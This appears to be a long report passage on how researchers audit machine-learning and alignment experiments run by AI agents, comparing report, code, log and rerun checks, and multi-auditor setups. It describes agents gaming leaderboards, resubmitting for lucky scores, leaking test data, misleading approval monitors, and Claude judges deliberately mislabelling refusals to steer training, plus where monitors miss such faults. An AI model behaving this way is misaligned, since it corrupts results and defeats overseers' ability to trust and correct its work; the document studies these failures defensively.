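From the report, the researcher can see which deviations the agent disclosed and whether anything requested is missing. Item 9 of the probe specification requires a list of the families in each set, as the code prints them. If the list is absent, or all ten families appear in both sets, the researcher already knows that something is wrong. If the agent writes that it tested the probe on 400 held-out transcripts, the researcher can't tell from that which split it used, because both splits give a test set of that size.

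Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how well an auditor can detect faults from a report alone. They used projects from two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. For each of four kinds of fault, they collected 200 examples, half with the fault. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each example once from the paper alone and once from the paper, run log and code.

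| Fault | Caught from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Caught with log and code | False alarms with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easier benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a misleading metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
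| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it flagged faulty projects about as often as sound ones. For leakage, the problem in the probe example, it flagged sound projects more often. Luo and colleagues had to add the leakage by hand, and they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no clue. A researcher who reads a report with a silent deviation may also have no clue to go on.

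A more capable auditor can't recover information that the report leaves out. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested this with GPT-5.6-Sol and a research system that records every step of its work. They took 50 claims from the system's report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

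### Comparing the numbers

The simplest numerical check is to search the agent's output files for every number in the report. This can catch a number that the agent invented or mistyped, but not the random split, because the 93% is in the output file.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this search, which looks only for the value, accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in two test samples. The study examined 211 numerical results from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for the national laboratory projects. Human labellers traced 158 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source. One paper credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that came from the baseline. Another presented the result of a single run as the average of three.

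Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. For example, one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program matched it to a file entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the result. The program also tries slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them.

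Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of the results in the papers, and most of the rest were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of an error. The program also depends on informative labels. If the probe agent saved its 93% as "test_accuracy", the label would fit a sentence about test accuracy even if the agent had measured it on a different split.

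A numerical check can reveal more if the researcher knows in advance what a faithful run should produce. Luo and colleagues gave two research systems data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong, so a run that used the data as supplied should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, one system reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up. The other system also made up data in one run and did not disclose this in its paper, but its score of 66% was below the 70% limit, so this check would not have caught it.

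The probe specification contains a similar check, the earlier score of 74% on used-car sales. The researcher could also ask the code to print how many test transcripts come from each family. A family split gives 200 from each of two families, while a random split gives about 40 from each of ten. These counts would make the most important instruction in the specification easy to check.

### Comparing the code with the specification

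An auditor can see the random split in the code, in the line that shuffles all the transcripts before dividing them. The code can also show that the agent read the wrong layer or left out a comparison. The auditor has to compare the code with the specification, because comparing it with the report may not reveal these errors. If the report describes "held-out data" and the code holds out 20% of the transcripts, the two match even if the specification required a different split.

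Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from the official grades for the national laboratory projects. One paper described a term in a model that the final simulation never applied. An auditor could find that mismatch by reading the code. Others reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats when the agent had run nine. Reading the code might not reveal these errors, since a program set to run 400 passes can stop early.

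Code can mislead an auditor in other ways. The agent may have written several versions and taken its result from an earlier one, or overridden a setting when it launched the program. A component can also sit unused in a module, as the molecular layer did.

People also struggle to find errors by reading code. Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper about one of their system's projects and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had the saved record of the run and an AI model that could answer questions about it, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The groups were very small, and the second group had both the record and the model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The second group reported 33 problems in total, 19 of which did not match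 a planted error, although some of those may have been real.

### Auditing the run log

Suppose the probe agent used the family split as instructed, got a disappointing 71%, and switched to a random split. The final code might look the same as if the agent had used the random split from the start. Only the log would show that it had tried the family split first.

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, built a system that searches run logs for 14 types of violation. Some concern citations or claims of novelty, but others describe ways in which the probe experiment could go wrong:

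| Type of violation | Example in the probe experiment |
|---|---|
| Constraint violation | The agent uses a random split although the specification forbids it |
| Outcome-dependent design change | The agent gets 71% with the family split and then switches to a random split |
| Selective reporting | The agent runs both splits and reports only the 93% |
| Test-case exploitation | The agent chooses the regularisation strength that scores best on the test families |
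| Result fabrication | The agent reports that it reproduced the 74% but never ran that check |
| Scientific reporting manipulation | The agent describes the random split as a test on unfamiliar families |

In RIDAR, one model reads the log in segments and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, constraints and results. It answers a fixed set of questions about each action or claim that could be a violation. The questions include whether the agent broke a constraint, whether a number comes from the metric, data split and run named beside it, and whether the agent changed its plan after an unfavourable result. A model from another company then checks each suspected violation against the log and searches for any that the first model missed. Ordinary software ensures that the models cover every segment and answer every question.

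To test RIDAR, 17 AI researchers annotated 60 logs averaging about 800 steps each. Of RIDAR's findings, 87.1% matched a violation the researchers had marked (precision), and it found 83.3% of the marked violations (recall). Violations that the researchers overlooked do not count against it, so its true recall may be lower.

Without the search for missed violations, recall fell from 83% to 39%. When Siow and colleagues kept the search but replaced the checking model, GPT-5.6-Sol, with the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna, recall fell to 54%. A researcher who asks a model to read a log once should therefore not expect to catch 83% of violations.

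RIDAR then examined 300 further runs and reported at least one violation in 299 of them, with an average of 13 per run. Rejecting every run with a reported violation would leave only one, so someone has to decide which violations affect the result. If the precision stayed at 87%, between one and two of the 13 would be false alarms.

More than half of the findings concerned misdescribed work or overstated conclusions. In one run, the agent combined several image classifiers and repeated its selection procedure 40 times to see whether it kept choosing the same ones. According to the report, the core classifiers appeared in over 90% of the repeats. The log shows that one appeared in 38 of the 40, but two others appeared in only 25 and 22. The agent later added a fourth without repeating the analysis.

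An orderly log makes the auditor's work easier. Queen and colleagues' system keeps a separate report and a copy of the code for each step, which gives their auditor a clear place to look. The auditor detected altered claims less reliably in the records of two other research systems. In one report, an error rate had been changed from 43% to 34%, and only five of nine audits caught the change, because the correct figure was hard to find in a notebook's output.

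The altered claims all contradicted the record, so this experiment did not test whether the auditor would notice an accurately reported departure from the instructions. But Queen and colleagues also describe a real departure of this kind. While building a model that predicts the effects of mutations, their system downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. An auditor traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers restored a checkpoint from before the download, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued.

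An auditor can also work while the experiment is running. Siow and colleagues reran 20 tasks with three agents each, 60 runs in all, while a simpler version of RIDAR sent its findings to the agent. They compared each run with an earlier run without feedback by the same agent on the same task. With feedback, runs ended with an average of 9.4 violations, down from 14.9. This may overstate the benefit, because much the same system gave the feedback and counted the violations. False citations, misused citations and misdescribed work also accounted for 198 of the net reduction of 328 violations, and an agent can correct a description without correcting the experiment. For example, the probe agent could add the random split to its report and never run the family split.

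### Running the experiment again

Rerunning the agent's code can reveal that the reported number came from another version of the program or depended on a lucky random seed. It cannot reveal the random split, because the same code splits the data the same way again. Rerunning is much more useful if the researcher changes the data.

For the probe, the researcher could replace the labels in the two test families with coin flips. With a family split, every test label would be random, so accuracy should be about 50%. With a random split, only about a fifth of the test transcripts would have random labels. If the probe still got 93% of the others right, its accuracy would be about 84%:

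0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 50% = 84.4%

The researcher would not have to read the code to see that the split was wrong.

Another approach is to keep the test data away from the agent. Zhong, Li and colleagues did this in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) after a pilot study in which agents tried to improve published scientific models. In five of the 12 pilot tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for instance by scoring only a favourable part of the test set or writing the answers into the code. In the main study, agents received only training and validation data, and a separate agent scored the finished models on the test data.

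The probe researcher could likewise give the agent eight families and hold back the other two. An agent that split the eight at random might still report 93%, but its probe would score around 71% on the two new families. The researcher would get roughly the right answer despite the deviation, and the gap between the scores would reveal a problem. However, this tests the finished probe, not the procedure that produced it, so a probe trained on layer 20 instead of layer 16 could pass unnoticed. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can improve its test score with dubious methods, so they also had an auditor read the logs.

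The check that takes the most work is to have another person or agent write the experiment from the specification without seeing the original code. If the new version scores 71% and the original 93%, the researcher knows to look for the cause of the difference. Matching scores are weaker evidence, because both versions may have made the same default choice, such as splitting the transcripts at random.

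### What a second auditor adds

The same problem affects auditors, since a second auditor helps only if it catches something that the first one misses. As an illustration, suppose a researcher receives 100 runs, 20 of which contain one silent deviation each. An auditor with RIDAR's recall of 83.3% would miss about 3.3 of the 20. If a second auditor had the same recall and its errors were independent, the two would both miss about 0.6:

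20 × (1 − 0.833)² ≈ 0.6

If the second auditor made exactly the same errors, the researcher would still miss 3.3. Most pairs of auditors probably fall somewhere in between. If *r* is the recall of each auditor and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a deviation is:

(1 − *r*)² + ρ*r*(1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the two would miss about 1.9 of the 20 deviations.

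These figures are only a rough guide, because RIDAR's recall is measured per violation rather than per run and averages over easy and hard cases. A deviation that leaves little trace in the log is hard for any auditor to find, so auditors tend to miss the same deviations even if the models have nothing in common.

A second auditor also adds false alarms. In Luo and colleagues' study, the auditor with the log and code flagged 30% of the sound projects. At that rate, one auditor would flag 24 of the 80 runs that had no silent deviation, and two with independent errors would together flag about 41.

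In *CrossAudit*, Dong and Chen (2026) argue that the auditor should come from a different company than the agent. They cite evidence that language models favour text they have written themselves, and they conjecture that models with similar training share blind spots. In their system, ordinary scripts run on each new piece of work before the auditor applies written rules to it. The auditor can block the work only by citing a rule, and it cannot overrule a failed script.

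Their trial does not show that this arrangement catches more errors. A program generated 30 small experiment records and planted 43 defects in 20 of them. Claude found 38 of the defects and GPT-5.1 found 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together they found all 43, but this is weak evidence for using both models, because GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 records, including the ten without defects, and an auditor that objects to everything will catch most of what another misses.

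The trial also did not compare an auditor from the agent's own company with one from another company, because neither model had written the records. Dong and Chen meant to keep the list of defects secret but published it by mistake, and they treat the results as exploratory.

Zhong and colleagues had three agents from different companies audit half of the runs in the main study, and all three agreed that no run contained misconduct. This agreement could mean that the runs were clean or that every auditor missed the same problem. The pilot runs provide better evidence, because auditors from all three model families flagged every known case of cheating. However, these cases were severe, and the auditors were looking for misconduct. The agents were free to choose their own methods, so the auditors were not checking whether they had followed a specified one.

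Alfaqeeh and colleagues found more disagreement. GPT-6-Astra had graded the national laboratory projects, and they had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two models agreed on 22 of the 30. Claude was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Nobody determined which model was right when they disagreed, so the study shows that the choice of auditor affects the results but doesn't show which auditor is better.

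Dong and Chen also hide the agent's messages and reasoning from the auditor so that the agent's justifications cannot sway it. As a result, the auditor can't see a doubt that the agent expressed during the run but left out of its report. One of RIDAR's questions is about such omissions. A researcher with two auditors could show one the full log and the other only the specification, code and outputs, although none of these studies tested that arrangement.

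### Auditing without expertise

An auditor from another company may understand the field no better than the agent does. In the astrophysics example, o3 replaced a specially derived equation with a textbook approximation. An auditor that knew only the textbook version might accept the code as correct. The studies of auditors do not show how common this is. RIDAR's tests covered only mathematics and machine learning, and Luo and colleagues used an artificial task about sequences of coloured shapes.

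A written specification lets an auditor check whether the agent followed the procedure without knowing why the procedure is right. The astrophysics paper printed its equation in full, so an auditor could have compared it with the code term by term. In the other astrophysics example, the instructions required the agent to use its earlier separation of the narrow and broad parts of each line, so an auditor could have checked whether the new code used those results. Neither check requires much knowledge of astronomy.

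This works only if the instruction is precise enough. Dong and Chen require each blocking rule to be "decidable", meaning that a competent reader can apply it to named files without further judgement. "No template may appear in both the training and test sets" is decidable, while "use an appropriate split" is not. One rule in their trial fell short of this standard. It required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry" in a results file, but some entries about convergence had units and no sources. GPT-5.1 applied the rule literally and flagged those entries, while Claude treated them as outside the rule's scope. Dong and Chen then made the scope more precise.

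Scripts are better than models at checking rules that involve arithmetic. In a later exercise, Dong and Chen's auditor had to decide whether two energies agreed after a unit conversion. It used the correct conversion factor but made multiplication errors as large as 20 times the difference it was checking. A four-line script gave the right answer every time.

For the probe experiment, a script can count the transcripts, check that no template appears in both sets and compare the used-car result with 74%. An auditor who knows nothing about deception can confirm from the code that the agent read layer 16 and from the log that it did not use the test families to choose the regularisation strength.

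Expertise matters more where the specification has a gap. Suppose the agent rescales the activations using the average over all 2,000 transcripts, including those in the test families. The specification does not mention rescaling. Item 5 prohibits using the test families to make any choice, but a literal auditor might not regard rescaling as a choice. Someone who knows machine learning would recognise it as a mild form of leakage. Expertise would also help if `families.csv` listed the same template under two names, because a script that relied on the file would find no overlap.

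An auditor without expertise can still help by listing every choice that the specification left open. An expert could read that list much faster than the whole log, and would probably notice the rescaling. The auditor should also say when it cannot tell what happened. Under Dong and Chen's rules, missing evidence is a problem to report, and any question that cannot be settled from the files and rules goes to a person. If the probe agent did not record which layer its saved activations came from, the auditor should report that the layer is unknown, even if everything else in the run matches the specification.

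## Overseeing delegated alignment experiments

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to tell whether they do. In alignment experiments, an auditor has less to compare a run with, because nobody knows what a faithful run should produce when the question is new. By contrast, an agent that reproduces a published paper can aim for the reported result, and the probe specification includes an earlier score of 74%.

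The measures used in alignment experiments are also indirect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that developers cannot safely give an advanced AI system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. An agent can improve results on a proxy without changing the property it is meant to measure.

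Many alignment experiments look like ordinary ones, so an agent can spoil them by following defaults that are harmless in ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`. Descriptive file names are good practice in most software, but the model under test could learn from this one what the test is for. Other experiments train a model on deliberately wrong labels, which an agent used to ordinary training might clean up.

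Overseers may also discover mistakes too late. An error in capabilities research usually shows up when the new model does badly on a benchmark. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment research may lack such safe feedback. If an experiment helps to justify deploying a model, the first sign of a substitution could be harm from that model.

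### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026, the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact described three alignment projects that it had given to fleets of four to six Claude agents. Each agent was told the task and how its work would be scored. It submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, which software scored on hidden data and ranked on a shared leaderboard. A run produced a couple of hundred submissions and usually lasted about 16 hours.

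The researchers also used "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was working towards. A judge model then gave a score from 0, for an agent that cared only about the measurement, to 100, for one that pursued the outcome the researchers wanted.

In one project, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise, and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings.

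Resubmitting the same method can raise its score because the leaderboard keeps the best result. Suppose a method's true score is 70 and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten identical submissions will score 71.5 on average, and the best of 100 will score 72.5. If re-evaluated, the winning submission would score 70 on average.

This did little damage to the first project, but it dominated another. In that project, the agents had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude and write a blog post arguing the case, which a language model scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and all the agents were resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score. When the researchers asked for better research, the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the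 score. A second run with a different Claude model went much the same way. The task may have encouraged this behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance.

Telling an agent the real goal may not prevent such behaviour. One programmer told Claude Fable that what mattered was a hidden test set, and not to overfit the validation score. The last 13 of its 20 submissions were still variations on one algorithm with different random seeds. The programmer had also required 20 submissions, which may have encouraged the agent to fill the quota.

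In the most successful project, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular cue, that would survive later training on other data. The scoring software applied one fixed round of training and checked whether the backdoor was still there. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once. They then devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. Arcadia's researchers think the agents did better work because they had no score left to raise. The three tasks differed in too many ways to confirm this, but a rerun with one fewer agent followed roughly the same course.

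Changing the measure helped here because the researchers wanted a durable backdoor and had no particular test in mind. If they had needed the fixed test to compare results with earlier work, the table of permitted changes would have required the agents to ask first. The run was also hard to follow because the agents described their work in increasingly private language, with submission titles such as "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0".

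### Asking agents what they are doing

The check-ins showed that some of the researchers' impressions had been too harsh and others too favorable. The researcher on the blog-post project had dismissed the whole second run, but the check-ins showed periods of real work. One agent restarted with a fresh context, stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from a research forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

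An agent's answer to a direct question is weak evidence, because the agent shapes it for the person asking and, as Arcadia's researchers accept, could lie. In one question, they asked whether the agent would behave differently without competition, which hints at what the researcher suspects. That hint can influence the answer, although it cannot disturb the original run because the researchers question a copy of the agent. The agent's submissions are better evidence, since ten nearly identical entries show score-chasing whatever the agent says about them.

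Self-reports can also miss a problem completely. In DriftBench, the commercial models flagged no broken constraints in their own checklists. Arcadia's agents were more candid, but its researchers did not measure how often a check-in missed misbehaviour visible in the log. For now, check-ins seem most useful for choosing which part of a long log to read first.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

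Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose an alignment problem with a clear numerical score. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels the data used to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

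If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a student that scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

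The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, so part of the 0.97 may come from selecting repeatedly on the same test data. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

In maths and coding, agents found ways to get high scores without learning from the weak teacher, substituting other methods for weak-to-strong supervision. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right and told the student to choose it. In the coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

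The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks and discovered them only after running the agents. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Testing on a different kind of data did not expose the shortcuts, because methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on harder questions from the same fields. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but neither account estimates how many they missed.

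As their main safeguard, Wen and colleagues took two methods developed on the chat data and applied them to maths and coding, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on those datasets.

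A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe the method as one of the top methods and give its PGR as 0.78, well below the best. Someone who read only the summary would therefore think a stronger method had failed.

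Wen and colleagues also found that agents scored higher when the instructions did not prescribe a workflow. Leaving the workflow open makes sense when the aim is to discover any method that works, but a researcher who needs a particular experiment can't give the agent the same freedom.

### Judges that choose a label for its consequences

Alignment experiments often use a language model to label the behaviour of another model, and a wrong label changes the result even if everything else runs as specified. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) found that Claude models sometimes gave a label they knew to be wrong because of how the label would be used.

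They collected 18 transcripts of simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. In some it had refused to help with an experiment meant to distress AI systems, and in others with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard prompt, the judge also learned that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour. The table shows how often two of the judges answered "compliant", over 90 calls per condition.

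| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" label discourages refusals | 86% | 74% |
| Consequence reversed, so "compliant" label is penalised | 17% | 3% |
| Refusals discouraged, with a stricter definition of compliance | 7% | 7% |
| Refusals discouraged, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

The reversed condition distinguishes this behaviour from honest error. A judge that had misunderstood the definition should make mistakes about equally often whichever label the developers planned to penalise, because the transcripts and the definition stayed the same. Opus 4.8 was wrong in only 3% of calls when the consequence was reversed, so it could apply the definition. In some of their written reasoning, the judges also acknowledged that the model had refused, then argued for the wrong label because of how that label would affect training.

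Some mistakes may still have been honest. When no consequence was stated, Mythos Preview was wrong in 28% of calls, and the judges often reasoned that a refusal complied with some higher rule. The stricter definition ruled out that reasoning, but it also led Mythos Preview to give no valid label in 76% of calls. Most of these were refusals, so the researcher can at least see that something is wrong.

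The same thing happened when a model carried out a whole audit. Lynch and colleagues asked Petri, an agent that tests other models in simulated conversations, to finish with a report and a label. When the label would discourage refusals, Petri mislabelled all ten runs with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, seven of ten with Sonnet 4.6 and none with GPT-5.4. When the consequence was reversed, Petri mislabelled none of the 30 runs. The report from one mislabelled run described the refusal accurately, so a program that collected only the labels would have missed a contradiction that a researcher reading the report would have noticed.

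Judges from other companies made far fewer of these errors. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. This does not show they are more reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about. A researcher can test any judge the same way, by changing the stated use of the labels on a sample of transcripts and checking whether the labels change.

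Sabotage is another risk. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) found that human auditors with full records of AI safety experiments mostly failed to tell sabotaged experiments from honest ones.

### How errors could add up to a false safety case

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could mislead developers even if no agent is trying to. They imagine each generation of agents helping to assess the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). One form of this assessment is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

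Their argument depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how well an honesty test predicts a model's behaviour after deployment. If people train agents on flawed judgements of such work, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, produce more research than people can review, and eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

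Researchers in other sciences make mistakes of judgement too, but later experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken assessment if it leads developers to deploy a dangerous model.

Even sound papers can together lead to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they may all be misleading. Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

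### One substitution in ten experiments

A repeated substitution has the same effect as a shared assumption. Suppose agents run the probe experiment on ten different language models and use the random split every time. Each result *x*ᵢ is then

*x*ᵢ = μ + *b* + *e*ᵢ

Here μ is the accuracy the researcher wants to know, which is 71% on unfamiliar families. The split adds the same error *b* of 22 points to every result, and *e*ᵢ is a random error with a standard deviation of three points. Averaging ten results shrinks the random part to 3/√10, or just under one point, but does not change *b*. The researcher gets an average of about 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 91% to 95%, when the true figure is 71%.

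If only two of the ten runs had used the random split, the average would be off by 4.4 points, and two scores near 93% would stand out from eight near 71%. When all ten runs have the same fault, no score stands out, and their agreement looks like confirmation of the result.

The effect on a safety decision can be much larger. Suppose a faithful test would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. Ten independent tests would all miss it about one time in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the agents replace the test in all ten experiments with an easier one that the model always passes. The chance that a dangerous model passes every test is then about 5%, and running another hundred experiments in the same way would not lower it.

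Nobody has measured how often agents repeat the same substitutions across alignment experiments, but agents tend to make the same choices, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' web-application experiments. Wen and colleagues' agents also converged on a few ideas unless each received a different starting direction. But different directions may not prevent a shared error, because agents can test ten ideas and split the data wrongly in every test.

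An audit of any one of the ten runs could reveal a fault that they all share. If only one run were faulty, a researcher who audited one at random would miss the fault at least nine times in ten. The auditor still has to recognise the fault, so it may be better for people to audit one run thoroughly than for the agents' own model to skim all ten.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to delegate only work that has a fixed test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents train small models to behave better in ten respects, such as being less deceptive or less prone to flattery. They accept that agents could be dangerous on work that people judge badly, but argue that their project is comparatively safe because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a method works. This avoids one source of error,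 but they acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves after deployment.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work. Much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and agents that do it well could help test more conceptual alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that this record depends on being able to correct mistakes safely. They therefore disagree partly about how many mistakes experiments on weaker, safer models would reveal.

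Others expect people to notice that AI-written research is unreliable and give it less weight. In that case, the main harm would be wasted effort, because people might give millions of AI-written papers no more weight in total than thousands of human-written ones. But discounting each paper separately does not correct for errors the papers share. Suppose each of ten experiments, taken at face value, doubles the odds that a model is safe, so that together they multiply the odds by 1,024. A cautious reader who gives each experiment half the weight multiplies the odds by √2 each time, which still multiplies them by 32 in total. If one fault makes all ten experiments uninformative, the odds should not change.

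Engineers who verify physical machines offer a more practical reply. They list the situations a system must handle and measure how many the tests have covered, so an auditor can check part of what would otherwise be an overall judgement. This would help show whether a set of experiments has gaps, but not whether the experiments measure the right thing or all contain the same error.

### Which checks have worked

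Chen and colleagues used the most complete checks in these alignment studies. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data and outside help. Another compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. The scoring system accepted only code that the monitors had approved, and the agents could not read the final test data.

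This checks fidelity to a written description, although the agent wrote the description, not the researcher.

Another monitor later read the logs, including the agents' reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, as Arcadia's agents had. In ten, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

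The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, and the 39 cases do not include any that the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. In some cases, the agents revealed what they were doing by stating in their reasoning that they planned to disguise it.

The study also checked whether each method clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check was too weak to support a strong conclusion. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 test questions, the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods do make the model worse at following instructions, even though no single drop was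 large enough to fail a method.

Several checks have caught drift in alignment work. Check-ins and log monitors exposed resubmission, testing on new datasets showed which methods depended on the original data, and changing the stated consequence exposed biased judges. None of these studies planted ordinary, unintended deviations in an alignment experiment and counted how many a check found. RIDAR's recall was measured in mathematics and machine learning, so it may not carry over to experiments with deliberately unusual set-ups.

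These studies also did not test whether agents stop and ask when an alignment specification tells them to, or whether a second team working only from the specification would notice a shared substitution. To test both, researchers could give agents ten alignment specifications, each with an unusual step that is easy to replace with a common one, and remove a file that the step needs. They could then count how many agents stop, how many disclose a change, and how many undisclosed changes each auditor finds.
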